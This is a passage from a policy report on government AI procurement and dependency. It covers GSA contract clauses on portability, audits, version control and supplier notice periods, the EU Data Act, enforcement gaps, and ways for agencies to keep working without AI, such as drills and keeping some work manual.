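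Model portability is harder to get. MeriTalk reports that the government owns any customisation made specifically for it, which might include a version of the model trained on an agency's cases. But the supplier keeps the underlying model, and the custom part is usually useless without it. When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the custom version, including its weights, unless the contracting officer says otherwise in writing, so an agency that forgets to ask could lose the version it paid for.

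The clause shifts only part of the cost of leaving to the supplier. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the supplier is liable for shutdown costs only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $4 million order with $3 million in shutdown costs, the supplier would pay at most $1 million. The agency would have to pay at least $2 million, plus the cost of starting again elsewhere.

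The EU's Data Act is more general. It began to apply in September 2025 and gives cloud customers the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer. As passed, the Act also bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. It protects both public bodies and private firms, and its broad definition of cloud services probably includes hosted AI models.

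The EU's Data Act also provides the best evidence that rules can lower switching costs. In early 2024, soon after it passed, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging egress fees, which customers pay to move data out, to customers who were leaving altogether. Amazon mentioned the Act in its announcement. In *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, Eyre recommends that US agencies refuse to pay egress fees.

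Britain's competition regulator reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched providers in a year, and it blamed technical differences between services as well as fees.

### Inspecting a model and controlling its versions

An audit right lets a customer, or someone acting for it, check a system instead of relying on the supplier's description. The GSA clause lets the government run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness. When a model works through several steps, the supplier must also provide a summary of the recorded steps. From this summary, an auditor could see, for example, that the model searched two databases but never opened a claimant's latest letter. The summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning, so the auditor might not learn why the model gave little weight to a letter it did open.

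In Burnat and Davidson's model, independent audits greatly reduce harm even when switching is expensive. The GSA clause mostly provides for tests by the government itself, which is a weaker safeguard. An agency that depends on a system has a reason to test it gently, because a bad result would oblige it to act. An inspector general or outside laboratory with the same access would have less reason to do so.

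Version control lets an agency protect itself from unwanted updates by pinning a system to a version it has tested, or rolling back to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. Wei and Shu include both among the powers a state should keep when it buys military AI. Suppose an update raises the share of benefit claims that a model recommends rejecting from 20% to 26%. If the office can roll back, it could restore the old version that afternoon while it investigates. Otherwise, it would have to accept the new recommendations or stop using the system.

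The GSA clause gives agencies time to react to model changes but, as far as the published summaries show, no right to keep an old version. A supplier must give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a model. If a change makes the model materially less safe or accurate, the supplier must report it within seven days. If the model's developer retires a version, the supplier must report that within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor.

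GSA's more detailed earlier draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to run the old and new models together for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one. A benefits office could have used that time to send the same letters to both models and compare the answers.

Pinning also has drawbacks. An old version may have security holes that the supplier has fixed only in newer ones, and an agency that stays on it for three years will face a bigger change when it upgrades. If the developer hosts the model, pinning lasts only as long as the developer keeps the old version running.

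### Spare suppliers, public models and in-house engineers

The Pentagon responded to its break with Anthropic by approving several suppliers. Eyre would require agencies to do the same for cloud computing, partly so that public services keep running if a provider fails and partly to stop the largest companies becoming more entrenched. He warns that an agency might hire Deloitte for one AI system and Accenture for another, then discover that both run on Amazon's cloud.

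A second supplier is useful only if the agency can switch to it. Wei and Shu recommend software that converts every model's answers into one common format, so that the rest of the agency's system doesn't have to change. They also propose asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policies, withdrew its service or failed certification. To answer this reliably, an agency has to run the second model on real work from time to time and test its updates. Many small agencies can't afford this, but a central body such as GSA could do the testing once for all of them.

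An agency that holds a model's weights has the firmest control over versions, since no supplier can retire its copy. But it may still know little about how the developer trained the model. The GSA clause reflects this difference. According to FedScoop, main contractors don't have to pass on its foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, but they do for models with only open weights.

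Public institutions have started to build their own fully open models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. Researchers can inspect its training data, which they can't do with ChatGPT. Apertus is much less capable than frontier models. A tax office might still use it to sort letters, but CAISI couldn't use it to find out what the newest commercial models can do.

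All of these safeguards need engineers who work for the government to write the common interface, run the tests and notice when a supplier's export file is missing records. But employing engineers does not guarantee careful adoption. Lavingia was working inside the government when he wrote the contract tool, and the department would have needed people with the time and authority to stop him. Governments can also lose these skills quickly. In March 2025, GSA closed 18F, its in-house team of technologists, which had spent a decade helping agencies build and buy software.

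### Are the terms enforced?

There is little evidence on whether these rules work. The GSA clause has been in force for less than two months, and no agency appears to have published an account of leaving an AI supplier more cheaply because of it or M-25-22. Agencies' records on high-impact uses have large gaps, but the 2025 inventory came before the deadline for M-25-21's main safeguards, so the gaps do not clearly show that agencies ignored the memo. The next inventory will be a better test of whether they complied.

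Government agencies have already had problems with lock-in from older technology. In 2024, GAO asked six agencies about software licences that made it harder or more expensive to use a different cloud company. Officials at five of them said such licences had caused problems. An agency with a policy against lock-in may still sign a restrictive licence because it needs the software quickly.

Enforcement also requires information that agencies often lack. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent 42 American agencies open-records requests about their algorithms. The agencies consistently lacked basic facts, such as what data a supplier had used to train a system. The GovAI Coalition now collects such facts on its form, but its reviewers mainly check that suppliers have answered every question. They leave each city to judge whether the answers are accurate.

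The GSA clause relies partly on suppliers to report their own breaches. A supplier must tell the government within 72 hours of learning that it has materially broken the clause. Legal 500 points out that companies that build products on someone else's model are responsible for it even though they don't control it, and may need its developer to tell them about a fault or a change. Such a supplier's ability to keep its promise to the agency therefore depends on its contract with the developer, such as OpenAI or Google.

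Eyre recommends that contracts list specific penalties for breaking rules on competition, including termination. Termination is a weak threat if the agency can't manage without the product. A smaller automatic penalty might work better, such as making the supplier lose 5% of its monthly fee for each week it fails to deliver a usable export of the agency's data. The agency could test this every year by requesting an export and trying to load it into a rival's system.

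### Working without AI

Even a contract that met all these conditions would mainly help an agency replace one supplier with another. The right to suspend a model at any time is worth much less if nobody can do the work while the model is off. An agency that wants to limit its technology dependency has to keep some ability to work without AI.

The easiest time to act is before the purchase. Eyre suggests that agencies first ask whether they could meet their aim without an AI system, or by building something with their own staff. A benefits office might find that a simpler form would eliminate most of the letters it wanted AI to read. Eyre's main concern is the market power of large technology companies, but asking this question also guards against technology dependency.

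Once people rely on AI, their own skills may decline. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before they adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI may not explain the whole decline. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

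Some skills seem to fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, planning the next step and noticing failed instruments. Officials might similarly remember how to fill in a decision form long after they have lost the habit of noticing when a medical letter doesn't fit the claim. Written manuals would do little to preserve this judgement.

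Drills can show how much an agency could still do without AI. For example, an office of 40 officials might handle 10,000 letters a week with AI but only 4,000, or 100 each, in a drill week without it. At that rate, a six-month suspension would leave about 156,000 letters unread. But if only 1,000 a week concern people who would otherwise lose their income, the staff could read all of those on time and let routine updates wait. To do this, the office needs a way to find the urgent letters without the AI.

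A one-day drill can be misleading, because staff can work late or put off difficult cases for a day but not for months. In May 2021, a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. Restoring everything took about four months.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks to have tested plans for leaving technology suppliers that support critical functions. A bank can comply by planning to switch to another supplier, so the rule addresses dependence on suppliers more than reliance on AI. A version for government could also require agencies to test plans for operating when no AI is available.

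Keeping some work permanently manual may be better than occasional drills. Suppose the benefits office sends a random 5% of its letters to officials who don't see the AI's answer. That is 500 letters a week, or full-time work for five people, who would cost £200,000 a year before overheads at £40,000 each. If all 40 officials took turns, they would all stay in practice. The office could also continuously compare their decisions with the model's, and a sudden rise in disagreements could reveal a bad update before claimants complained.

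This would not be enough for every service. People can take over reading letters, though more slowly, but they can't examine 1.4 billion payments a year or respond to an automated cyberattack at machine speed. For such work, the realistic fallback may be simpler software that applies fixed rules, as the Small Business Administration did when it checked pandemic loans for warning signs. An agency using this fallback would catch less fraud for a while, but it could keep paying people.

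Drill results would also help legislators. A parliament considering a law to suspend a dangerous type of model could see which services would slow down, by how much and for how long. Without such figures, it would have to rely on each agency's own prediction of the disruption. An agency that wants to keep its AI could fail a drill on purpose, so it would be safer for auditors to choose the date and count the letters.
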